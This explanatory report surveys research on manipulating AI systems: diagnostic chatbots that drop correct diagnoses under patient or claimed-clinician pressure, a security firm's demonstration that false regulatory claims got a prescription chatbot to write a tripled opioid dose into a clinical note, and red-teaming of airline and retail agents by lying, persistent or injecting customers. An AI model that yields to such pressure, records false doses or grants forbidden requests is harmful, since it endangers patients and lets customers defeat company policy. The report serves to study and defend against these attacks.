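The neighbours had almost no effect on these four models, while the clinicians lowered accuracy in all seven. But the clinicians also sounded more certain in the original messages, and only they had reviewed the case. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a control with GPT-5-mini, changing only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% with the clinicians and 71.8% with the laypeople, a gap of about 7 points, compared with 14 for the original messages. The description alone seems to account for roughly half of the effect in this model.

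MedGemma and Med42, which were trained further on medical text, lost the most when the opinion came from clinicians. Such training might make a model defer to doctors, but the study did not compare the same model before and after it. Manoranjan and colleagues tested both MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B, the model Google built it from. When a patient pressed for a wrong disease close to the correct one, MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations and Gemma-3-27B in 79.2%. Medical training may therefore help a model resist pressure from patients but not from clinicians.

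The models replaced right answers with wrong ones even when they were allowed to abstain. After receiving the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini changed 116 correct diagnoses to wrong ones and 43 to abstentions. About 88% of those wrong diagnoses were the ones given in the advice.

Accuracy rose with each clinician who supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority stayed the same. Part of the benefit came simply from the message naming the correct disease. In another control, GPT-5-mini scored 59.4% when the message named only the wrong diagnosis and 82.9% when it named both without any votes. When the message added that only one clinician in five supported the correct diagnosis, accuracy fell to 62.4%, so the votes also mattered. An attacker would leave out the correct diagnosis and report a unanimous panel.

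### Errors that need no misleading suggestion

A long medical conversation can end in a wrong diagnosis even when nobody tries to influence it. The cases in ROUNDS come from MINT, an earlier benchmark that *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced to study how models handle evidence that arrives in pieces. Although nobody in MINT proposes a wrong disease, the 11 models tested were on average about four points less accurate when they saw the question only after the last piece of evidence than when they received the whole case at once.

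Models lost much more accuracy when they had the question from the start, because they answered too soon. Although their instructions were to wait until they had enough information, they gave more than 55% of their first answers within the first two turns. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right in 76.5% of cases and its final answers in 94.8%, close to the 95.5% it achieved with the complete case. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in only 1.7%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, more often changed its answers from right to wrong.

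For GPT-5-mini, the two studies together make it possible to separate the losses on the MedQA cases:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole case at once, with options | 95.5% |
| Evidence in pieces, question last, with options | 95.0% |
| Evidence in pieces, no options | 75.0% |
| The same, after clinicians suggest a wrong diagnosis | 56.0% |

Delivering the information in pieces barely lowered accuracy. Leaving out the answer options lowered it by about 20 points, and adding the misleading opinion lowered it by another 19. Some of that 19-point drop comes from allowing the model to abstain, which it could not do in the row above. Across all five question sets, this change alone lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by three points.

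In MINT, the model receives the evidence whether or not it asks for it. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) made 15 models obtain the evidence themselves by interviewing a simulated patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than when the same models had the complete record. GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6%. The simulated patients answered from the case record and did not argue for a wrong disease. The models uncovered only 10% to 37% of the available information because they asked poor questions or stopped early. On 60 hard cases with the same simulated patient, three resident physicians averaged 48% accuracy, compared with 27% for five models, and needed fewer turns.

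In a medical chatbot that conducts its own interviews, poor questioning may therefore cause more wrong diagnoses than any suggestion from the patient. A wrong diagnosis at the end of a long chat is also weak evidence of manipulation. To measure the effect of a suggestion, researchers need to compare the conversation with the same one without the suggestion. Manoranjan and colleagues found that even when the patient accepted the diagnosis and asked only practical questions, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 20.2% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 7.9%.

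### When changing the diagnosis is right

One objection is that these experiments penalize models for being open to correction. Patients often raise possibilities that a doctor has missed, and a second opinion is useful because it can change the first. In the accuracy version of stick-or-switch, a model that never changed its answer would show no loss from the conversation, but it would be dangerous as a doctor. Xiao and colleagues accept this point and test separately whether a model corrects an initial error when it receives valid evidence. The two-turn version by Guo and colleagues serves a similar purpose.

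The objection is strongest for the clinicians in ROUNDS. Suppose a model gives disease A a probability of 75%, disease B 10% and everything else 15%. An experienced clinician then favours B. If clinicians name B in 80% of the cases where the patient has it and in 10% of the others, Bayes' rule raises B to 47% and lowers A to 44%. Switching to B is then correct, although it will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The clinicians in ROUNDS who spoke only for one disease were always wrong because the researchers designed them that way, and no model could have detected this.

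The calculation assumes that the clinician exists. If the user would type the same sentence whatever the patient had, the sentence gives no information about the diagnosis, and the probability of A should stay at 75%. A chatbot that cannot check the claim has to decide how far to trust the user. A careful doctor might also believe the claim, so an attacker who invents a clinician is deceiving the chatbot more than pressuring it.

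Some changes of diagnosis are harder to excuse because they follow only a patient's gut feeling, which is very weak evidence about a disease. Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 cases, with simulated patients who added no clinical information. One kind of patient expressed a vague feeling that the diagnosis was wrong, without naming an alternative or citing a source. After three turns, the models had changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of these conversations on average, 49 percentage points more often than with patients who asked practical questions. The models often changed even the diagnoses to which they had given the highest confidence rating, from 27% of the time for MedGemma-27B to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B.

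Some of those changes may have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, since no model began with more than about 60% accuracy on the MedQA cases. It is fairer to count only the diagnoses that were correct at the start. When patients pressed for a wrong disease close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 kept 79.4% of its correct MedQA diagnoses, GPT-5.6 Luna kept 70.0% and Gemma-3-27B kept 17.7%. Giving up a correct diagnosis under this pressure is sycophancy in the sense used earlier.

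The simulated patients are a further weakness, and it isn't obvious which way they distort the results. Those in the study by Manoranjan and colleagues describe their cases in clinical detail that few laypeople could supply, which should make a correct diagnosis easier to defend. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) point out in *MTDiag* that real patients are often vague or forgetful and may contest a diagnosis after hearing it. To imitate this, they generated their patients' lines with a model trained on real users' chats, because ordinary chatbots produce text that is too neat.

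Mohamed and colleagues cite a trial with 1,298 participants in which language models working alone identified the medical condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The participants wanted the right answer, so the trial supports testing with real users, but it doesn't show how well users would resist or carry out an attack.

### From a mistaken patient to an attacker

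An attacker usually needs one particular wrong diagnosis, such as one that leads to a certain drug, so many of the changes in diagnosis in these studies would be useless to an attacker. An attack success rate corresponds more closely to how often the models adopted the patient's own suggestion. In the conversations where Manoranjan and colleagues' patients named a specific false belief, this happened only 23.2% of the time, although the models changed their leading diagnosis 42.7% of the time.

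By the same calculation, in about 10% of all cases in ROUNDS, GPT-5-mini began with the correct diagnosis and ended with the one the clinicians had suggested. For MedGemma-27B, the figure was about 30%.

The plausibility of the suggested disease also matters. When the patient suggested a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the disease was invented, the rates were 0% and 2.8%, although Gemma-3-27B accepted it half of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants, and the researchers ran both with reasoning turned off. Settings that allow more reasoning might do better, but the study did not test them.

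These averages could understate what a determined attacker can achieve, because an attacker can choose the most effective approach. Among the four kinds of patient who named a disease, the average adoption rate ranged from 12.6% to 43.0%, and it was highest for patients who said that they had a rare condition and that doctors had dismissed them for years. In Ping and colleagues' follow-up challenges, false claims succeeded in 9.0% of trials when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson. Neither study let the simulated user learn over many conversations which approach worked best, whereas Cheng and colleagues' attackers did learn this against the negotiation bot.

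Ping and colleagues had some users back their false claims with invented medical sources, which did not always make the claims more successful. When the claim came in the first message, several invented sources raised its success rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. When it came after the model had answered, they lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. Two of the models spent a larger share of their written reasoning on the user's claim and sources when these challenged an earlier answer, which may explain why the models caught more of the fakes. This explanation is tentative because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

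A chatbot can retrieve the right medical reference and still abandon its answer when a user challenges it. Giving the model the verified answer in its instructions reduced the success rate of follow-up challenges only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

Guo and colleagues mention that someone could deliberately make a model unreliable by repeating suggestions, but they did not test this. In their experiment and the others in this section, a single language model both held the conversation and gave the diagnosis, so the results on bare suggestions may not apply to a system such as MoBayes.

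Of these studies, *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) comes closest to testing a user with something to gain. Its 600 five-turn dialogues include patients who demand a medication or treatment and patients who resist care. The 20 models tested often shifted towards unsafe agreement as the patient repeated the demand. Instructions that warned against sycophancy made several models more robust but did not eliminate the problem. A model's wrong judgement can get the patient a drug only if it reaches a person or system that can prescribe.

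## False information in a prescription chatbot's notes to doctors

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic, a New York start-up, decides whether patients with chronic conditions should get more of a drug they already take (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). No US state had approved such a program before.

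In March, the security firm Mindgard reported that it had used false regulatory information to make Doctronic's public chatbot write a medical note with a tripled opioid dose. Nobody received the drug, and the pilot does not cover opioids. But the false dose had moved from the conversation into the kind of note doctors use when they prescribe.

### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the system renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, despite its title. The system can renew only the drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, such as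 opioids. According to the same office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests.

A patient first proves their identity through an outside company and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a national network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The chatbot then asks whether the drug still works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system uses the answers to recommend a renewal or pass the case to a doctor. It must pass on any case with conflicting information, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

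Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after the system makes it. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The reviewing doctors are Doctronic's own employees, as MedCity News reported in *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*.

### False statements in a SOAP note

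Clinicians often record a consultation as a SOAP note, named for its four parts. The subjective part contains what the patient reports, the objective part contains measurements and examination findings, the assessment is the clinician's judgement of the problem, and the plan is the proposed treatment. Doctronic's chatbot can write such notes, and Doctronic tells clinicians on its *for providers* page to double-check the chatbot's work.

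The format separates claims from findings, so a careful reader can judge how well supported each statement is. If a patient on a blood thinner says he has had no bleeding and the note puts this in the subjective part, the doctor knows it rests on the patient's word. But if a chatbot accepts a user's false claim about a drug's standard dose and writes that dose into the plan, the dose looks like the system's own recommendation, and the doctor would have to read the chat to find out where it came from.

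A note also remains after the chat ends. SC Media reported that most of Mindgard's manipulations affected only a single session, but that the altered dose entered a SOAP note that could go to a clinician for approval. Errors can spread further when other software reuses the note. In *Putting AI-based copilot to work*, the Australian Physiotherapy Association describes a program that converts SOAP notes into referral letters, treatment plans and material for patients.

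### Mindgard's result

Mindgard grew out of Lancaster University and sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding flaws. It tested the public chatbot in January and gave its report first to Axios, which published *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. After receiving the false regulatory information, the chatbot said the standard dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, was 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual dose for most adults. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, called such systems some of the easiest targets of his career. Neither Axios nor MedCity News gives a success rate, so it is unclear from their accounts how reliably the attack worked.

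Mindgard said it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and got an automated message two days later saying that the issue was resolved. On 27 January, it told the company that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Support closed the ticket again two days later.

The false information was about medicine in general, whereas a patient's lie would normally be about his own symptoms or history. This makes the chatbot's mistake harder to excuse, because a doctor who heard from a patient that a regulator had tripled the standard dose of an opioid would look it up. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that language models cannot inherently distinguish safe data from instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to the same weakness. Garraghan called the result an indictment of the whole industry more than of Doctronic.

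### The replies from Doctronic and Utah

Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot could produce such text. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, told Axios that all its programs exclude controlled substances "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". He told MedCity News that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in the pilot. In the Utah version, he said, the drug comes from the patient's records, the dose must pass a check against outside clinical databases, and unusual behaviour sends the case to a doctor. Another AI layer monitors conversations for risky behaviour. Pavelle said a researcher might convince the chatbot to announce a changed prescription, but the chatbot could not change one.

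Utah's AI office similarly wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

The contract supports much of this defence. Three months before Mindgard's test, it already required the check against pharmacy records, banned changes to treatment and excluded controlled drugs, so Doctronic did not invent these safeguards in response. Oxycodone is not on the list of eligible drugs. If ordinary code enforces that list, as Pavelle's account implies, the pilot would not renew oxycodone whatever dose the chatbot wrote into a note.

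However, a description of safeguards is weaker evidence than a test of them. Garraghan said that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (The Next Web, 2026) called the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive. The state's statement about "typical users" also doesn't cover people who try to deceive the system, and the hard stops it mentions apply only to controlled drugs.

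An attacker can also keep trying more easily with the public chatbot, which is free and anonymous by default. The pilot requires patients to verify their identity, which is meant to stop one person from using several accounts, so repeated attempts would be easier to trace.

### Facts that only the patient supplies

The opioid demonstration is a poor guide to what could go wrong with the drugs on the list. It is more useful to look at where the pilot gets each fact:

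| Fact | Source in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Identity | Outside identity-checking company |
| Drug, dose and schedule | Photograph of the label or bottle, compared with pharmacy records |
| Whether the drug is eligible | Fixed list |
| Side effects, allergies, and whether the drug still works | Patient's answers |
| New illnesses and recent tests | Patient's answers |

A false dose in the chat would conflict with the pharmacy record, so the pilot can probably stop the kind of error that Mindgard produced. It is less protected against a false statement about the patient's health. The policy memorandum lists what pharmacy records lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings and diagnoses that a patient might not volunteer. A hospital may also have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. If the patient conceals such a fact, the system may follow its guidelines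 correctly and still renew a drug that it should not.

Pavelle conceded that people might try to get improper doses of drugs on the list, but doubted that there was a large black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients may have motives other than resale, such as avoiding the cost of an appointment or fearing that a doctor would stop the drug. The list includes blood thinners, for example, which can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gave this example in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

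For three drugs of this kind, the memorandum proposed that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and pass any positive answer to a doctor. It also proposed regular doctor visits and up-to-date laboratory results on file. The questions help honest patients who have not connected a symptom with the drug, but only the visits and laboratory results provide evidence that does not depend on what the patient types.

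The office considered requiring a full health record for every renewal and decided against it. It argued that a strict rule could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that existing ways to get a refill often work without a full record. For example, Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug using only the pharmacy's own records. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share a health record or take a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why.

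That comparison is reasonable for honest patients, but the office acknowledged its limits in the memorandum. A pharmacist usually talks to the patient face to face and may know them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The office also wrote that up-to-date information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's whole subject.

### Whether a reviewing doctor would catch the error

Doctronic gave Utah a figure of 99.2% agreement with doctors as evidence of its system's accuracy. The figure comes from a study by the company's own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth cases, and it measures how often the AI system's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. The study did not cover prescription renewals, test what happens when a user gives the system false information, or measure how often a doctor notices a mistake in a note.

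Doctors can have a high rate of agreement with the system without checking its notes. Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 notes, five of which contain a false dose. Catching all five and approving the rest would give an agreement rate of 99.5%, while approving every note unread would give 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give doctors notes with known errors and count how many they catch.

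The pilot's own results show less agreement and suggest that its doctors do more than approve whatever they receive. *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (TechTarget) reports data from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious 31% of the time. Across both groups, the first doctor agreed with the system in about 85% of cases.

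Utah reached a higher figure, 97%, by counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed the case when the first asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second doctor usually disagreed with that request. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because no second doctor checks the renewals that the first one approved. Some of the overruled requests may have been needless, but the procedure would not find an error that the first doctor missed.

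The more basic limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If a patient conceals bleeding, the system and the doctor can both conclude that the blood thinner is appropriate, and the case will count as an agreement in the data. The doctor would catch the error only by doubting the patient's answer or checking another record.

A tripled dose is easier to catch, since a doctor can compare it with the previous prescription. But some patients who are used to opioids do take 30 milligrams of OxyContin every 12 hours, so the number alone might not alert a hurried reader. According to the policy memorandum, in ordinary practice a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review of recent tests. A false note in such a queue might well go unnoticed.

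Doctors are meant to review the system's work more closely in the pilot's first phase. Under the contract, they are to assess how accurately the system took the patient's history, and the system logs its decisions so that they can trace its reasoning. Thomas Savage, a physician at Doctronic, told MedCity News that he and his colleagues were closely reviewing the output of every patient interaction. Doctors can do that for a few hundred patients, but it takes up much of the time the system is supposed to save.

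### Doctors' objections and the pilot's status

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the program immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board said that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day because, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. That is true only of the program's first phase. The state and the board have since formed a working group.

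In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board about the planned reduction in review. It argued that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use, and warned of automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to trust a computer's recommendation too much. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is evidence from independent studies on whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves refills. The college did not discuss patients who deceive the system, but a doctor who trusts the system's notes too readily would also be less likely to question false information a patient had planted in them.

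Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told the Associated Press that doctors' resistance came mainly from economic fears. Doctors do have income to lose, but this doesn't weaken the college's point about agreement rates. A better reply to the college is that delay also harms patients. The policy memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes roughly 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. Extra checks that turn away honest patients would add to those obstacles.

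The later phases would leave far fewer chances to catch a false statement. In the second phase, a doctor might discover the error only after the patient has collected the drug. In the third, if doctors sampled 5% to 10% of renewals at random, they would have a 19% to 34% chance of reviewing at least one of a patient's four renewals. The contract says doctors will review every decision in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that they will review a sample of 10% of cases.

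About three months after the launch, Utah's AI office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that the disagreements between doctors and the system carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". By July, the state had removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and the Associated Press reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the state had started an independent review of the data, which had previously come from Doctronic's own doctors. On 12 October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in human oversight as a plan that depended on safety results. The contract's first 12 months were due to end later that month, and the contract could be extended once,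 by up to a year.

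## Airline and shop agents persuaded to break their rules

In Utah's pilot, the system checks a drug's dose against pharmacy records regardless of what the patient types. An AI customer-service agent for an airline or a shop can usually consult records too, but the language model often controls whether the agent checks them and how it applies the rules to what it finds. In 2025, researchers at IBM measured how often such agents grant requests that company policy forbids. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 42.5% of airline conversations when the customer simply asked, and in 70.0% when the customer knew the policy and lied to get around it.

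### A simulated customer, a policy and a database

The IBM team adapted a test from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), often written tau-bench. One language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction about who the customer is and what they want. Another is the agent, with a written policy and tools that read or change a database. The customer sees only the agent's messages. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, with a database of 2,000 reservations, and 115 retail tasks, with a database of 1,000 orders.

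Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final version and checks that the agent told the customer any figures they needed. The wording of the agent's replies doesn't otherwise affect the score. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule if the database doesn't record the violation, for example if it makes a change without first getting the customer's confirmation.

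The tools enforce some of the policy, so a customer can persuade the agent to break a rule only if no tool enforces it. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin class.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extends the framework with a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to guide them through some of the steps. *FraudBench* (2026) uses a similar setup to test banking agents against fraudulent callers.

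### From a service test to a security test

An agent can fail a tau-bench task without giving the customer anything improper, for instance by never calling the right tool. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), the IBM study, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the particular forbidden action that the customer wants.

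To find forbidden requests, the researchers ran an agent without the policy on all 50 airline tasks and looked for actions missing from the answer key. They inspected these by hand and kept 20 cases in which the customer wanted something the policy prohibits. Most retail requests were legitimate, so they added a rule that the agent must verify a secret code before changing an order. The tool that checks the code always rejects it, which turned 30 ordinary requests into forbidden ones. They called the combined set tau-break and ran each case four times, with up to 30 turns per conversation.

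The simulated attacker is a language model given the policy. It claims facts that would permit the request, omits facts that would rule it out, and keeps trying after a refusal.

### Facts the agent could have looked up

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a ticket that can be cancelled only with travel insurance, and falsely claims to have bought some. The agent has a tool for looking up the reservation, which shows whether the customer is insured. If the agent cancels the ticket without checking, it has relied on the conversation to decide eligibility when it could have used the reservation record. Someone reading only the chat might also believe the customer, but a careful clerk would check the reservation first.

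The airline can't check every condition against its database. Insurance typically covers illness but not a change of plans, and a reservation doesn't show why the customer wants to cancel. The airline can rely only on what the customer says, as the Utah system does when it asks about side effects.

These are the results for GPT-4o on the 20 airline cases, with GPT-4o also playing the customer:

| Customer | Success in one try | Success in at least one of four tries |
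|---|---|---|
| Uses a stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Simply asks | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Keeps insisting | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Injects instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Makes emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Knows the policy and lies | 70.0% | 85.0% |

The stock jailbreak did no better than a plain request, probably because models are not trained to refuse to cancel flights. The differences among the first five rows are too small to rank the methods with confidence, since five percentage points are only four conversations out of 80.

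The attacker's success rate fell to 55.0% without the step in which it picked out the relevant rules from the policy. The smaller GPT-4o-mini was a less effective attacker, succeeding against GPT-4o in only 42.5% of tries. When GPT-4o attacked the other four models in the study, its success rate ranged from 53.8% against DeepSeek-V3 to 80.0% against Qwen2.5, a model with about 70 billion parameters.

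The retail attacks worked less often. At least one of four tries succeeded in 6.7% (GPT-4o) to 46.7% (Qwen2.5) of cases, and a single try succeeded in 2.5% to 31.7%. A customer who simply asked never succeeded against GPT-4o. The retail rule is probably easier to follow because it requires one specific check, and the tool returns a plain no. An airline agent may have to find the reservation, read several fields and check them against a condition in a long policy.

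### What a second try is worth

Nakash and colleagues report their results as pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If a case has n trials and c of them succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k trials picked at random from the n are all failures.

If a case has two successes in four trials, pass@1 is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, because two of the four trials are failures. Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, because only one of the six possible pairs contains both failures. Pass@3 is 1, because any three trials must include a success. The researchers average each of these values over all the cases.

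Tau-bench uses a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. In the same example, pass^2 is 1/6, or about 0.17. That measure suits a company that needs its agent to serve every customer correctly. But an attacker needs only one success, so even if an agent usually refuses a forbidden request, a customer can still get it granted by trying again in a new chat.

Starting a new chat helps more if failures are random than if they are tied to the request. If every try against GPT-4o had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of four tries would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 85%. The published averages for one, two, three and four tries are enough to work out how the successes were distributed. The attack worked all four times in 11 of the 20 airline cases, some of the time in six and never in three. When the customer simply asked, the request worked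 every time in four cases and some of the time in eight.

A real customer might gain more from trying again than the simulated attacker did. The attacker adjusted to the agent's replies within a conversation but learned nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas a person could remember which explanation the agent accepted. The company could also learn, for example by recording refusals on the customer's account so that the agent can see them in the next conversation.

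### Three reminders that were not enough

The researchers tested three defences, all of which only change the text the agent receives. One ranks the policy above all other instructions and the user's messages last. Another repeats the whole policy before each reply. The third repeats only the rules relevant to the request. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4o on the airline cases:

| Defence | Customer simply asks, one try | Policy-aware attacker, one try | Policy-aware attacker, four tries |
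|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Policy ranked first | 43.8% | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Whole policy repeated | 38.8% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 25.0% | 36.2% | 55.0% |

Repeating the relevant rules nearly halved the attacker's success rate in a single try, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 11 of the 20 cases. This defence helped the other models less. Across all five models, it lowered the average success rate from about 68% to 51% in one try and from 85% to 76% in four tries. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with each of the three defences than with none.

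Even these results may be optimistic, because the researchers selected the relevant rules for each case in advance and reused them in every trial. A deployed system would have to infer the relevant rules from a conversation in which the customer is trying to disguise the request.

None of the defences makes the agent look anything up. If the agent wrongly believes the customer has insurance, a reminder that only insured customers may cancel will not stop it, because it thinks the rule allows the cancellation. Reminders should help more with agents that have the right facts but forget the rule, which may be why they also reduced the success of customers who simply asked.

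### Twenty cases and a simulated customer

The 70.0% comes from only 20 airline cases, so its 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points, treating the cases as a random sample of forbidden requests. Running each case four times does little to narrow this margin, because the four trials usually end the same way. The cases also share one policy and one database, so they can't show how agents would do under another airline's rules.

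Plain requests succeeded 42.5% of the time, so a customer who used no deception might have obtained most of the forbidden actions that the attacker did. Lies and persistence added 27.5 points, bringing the rate to 70.0%. Yao and colleagues had found that GPT-4o completed only about 35% of the original airline tasks, so it often misapplied the rules even when nobody was trying to mislead it. A company that saw only the 70.0% figure might buy protection against manipulation when its agent first needs to handle ordinary requests correctly.

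Simulated customers are another weakness, even in tests of honest behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the 165 tau-bench tasks. The models were more cooperative, more alike in style and gave more information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. Agents therefore completed more tasks with simulated customers than with people.

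In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Neither study measured how well people cheat, so it is unclear whether a dishonest person would do better or worse than the IBM attacker. A person may be more inventive, but few customers would study the policy and keep to a plan for 30 turns.

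### What changed with the models of 2026

The models in the IBM study are now old, and their successors handle ordinary customer service much better. The best model on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard for airline tasks scored 80.0% on 20 November 2026, more than twice GPT-4o's score on the original version of the benchmark.

The IBM attack has also become less effective. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, ran it on the same 20 airline cases against an agent using GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 20.0% of tries, compared with 70.0% against GPT-4o. Two external guards, one of them PolicyGuide itself, lowered the rate to 12.5% and 8.7%. Separate teams ran the GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 tests, so the change of agent may not explain the whole 50-point drop, but the drop is too large to dismiss as chance.

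An earlier paper, *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), tested agents on 24 airline tasks that they should refuse, using the usual simulated customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 95.8% of the tasks correctly in all four trials, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each managed 75.0%. A single standard lie no longer has much effect on GPT-5.4. Adding a false claim that a supervisor had approved the request didn't change its result, and a false claim that the customer had already passed an identity check lowered it by only one task.

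Attacks written for particular situations still work on newer models. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes 17 retail scenarios in which the customer wants something the policy explicitly forbids. In one, the customer wants the shop to send a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. Unlike the IBM attacker, these customers have not seen the policy and must find its limits by talking to the agent. Each has a believable story and a set of tactics for pressing the request, and adapts to the agent's replies.

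In a further set of tests, the customer first asks for something legitimate and unrelated, and begins the attack after the agent has helped. These are the failure rates for three recent models:

| Model | No persuasion strategy | Story and persistence | The same, after an unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
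| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |

These rates are not directly comparable with IBM's because Hashemi Rad and colleagues also count a failure when the agent resists the forbidden request but then does not complete a permitted alternative that the customer accepts. An agent that becomes suspicious and refuses everything would fail on this measure, though the attacker would have gained nothing. The true attack success rates are therefore below the figures in the table. The comparison across each row is more informative. Persuasion raised the failure rate of all three models by 13 to 16 points.

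The higher failure rate after an unrelated request is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to trust built up by the earlier help. To check whether the agents had forgotten the policy, they sent it again before the attack, but this did not help. For GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash together, the failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it. In the IBM study, repeating the whole policy before every reply did help GPT-4o. When the attack came without the unrelated request, two external guards lowered the failure rate by eight to nine points on average across six models, and by less than three points for Claude Opus 4.8.

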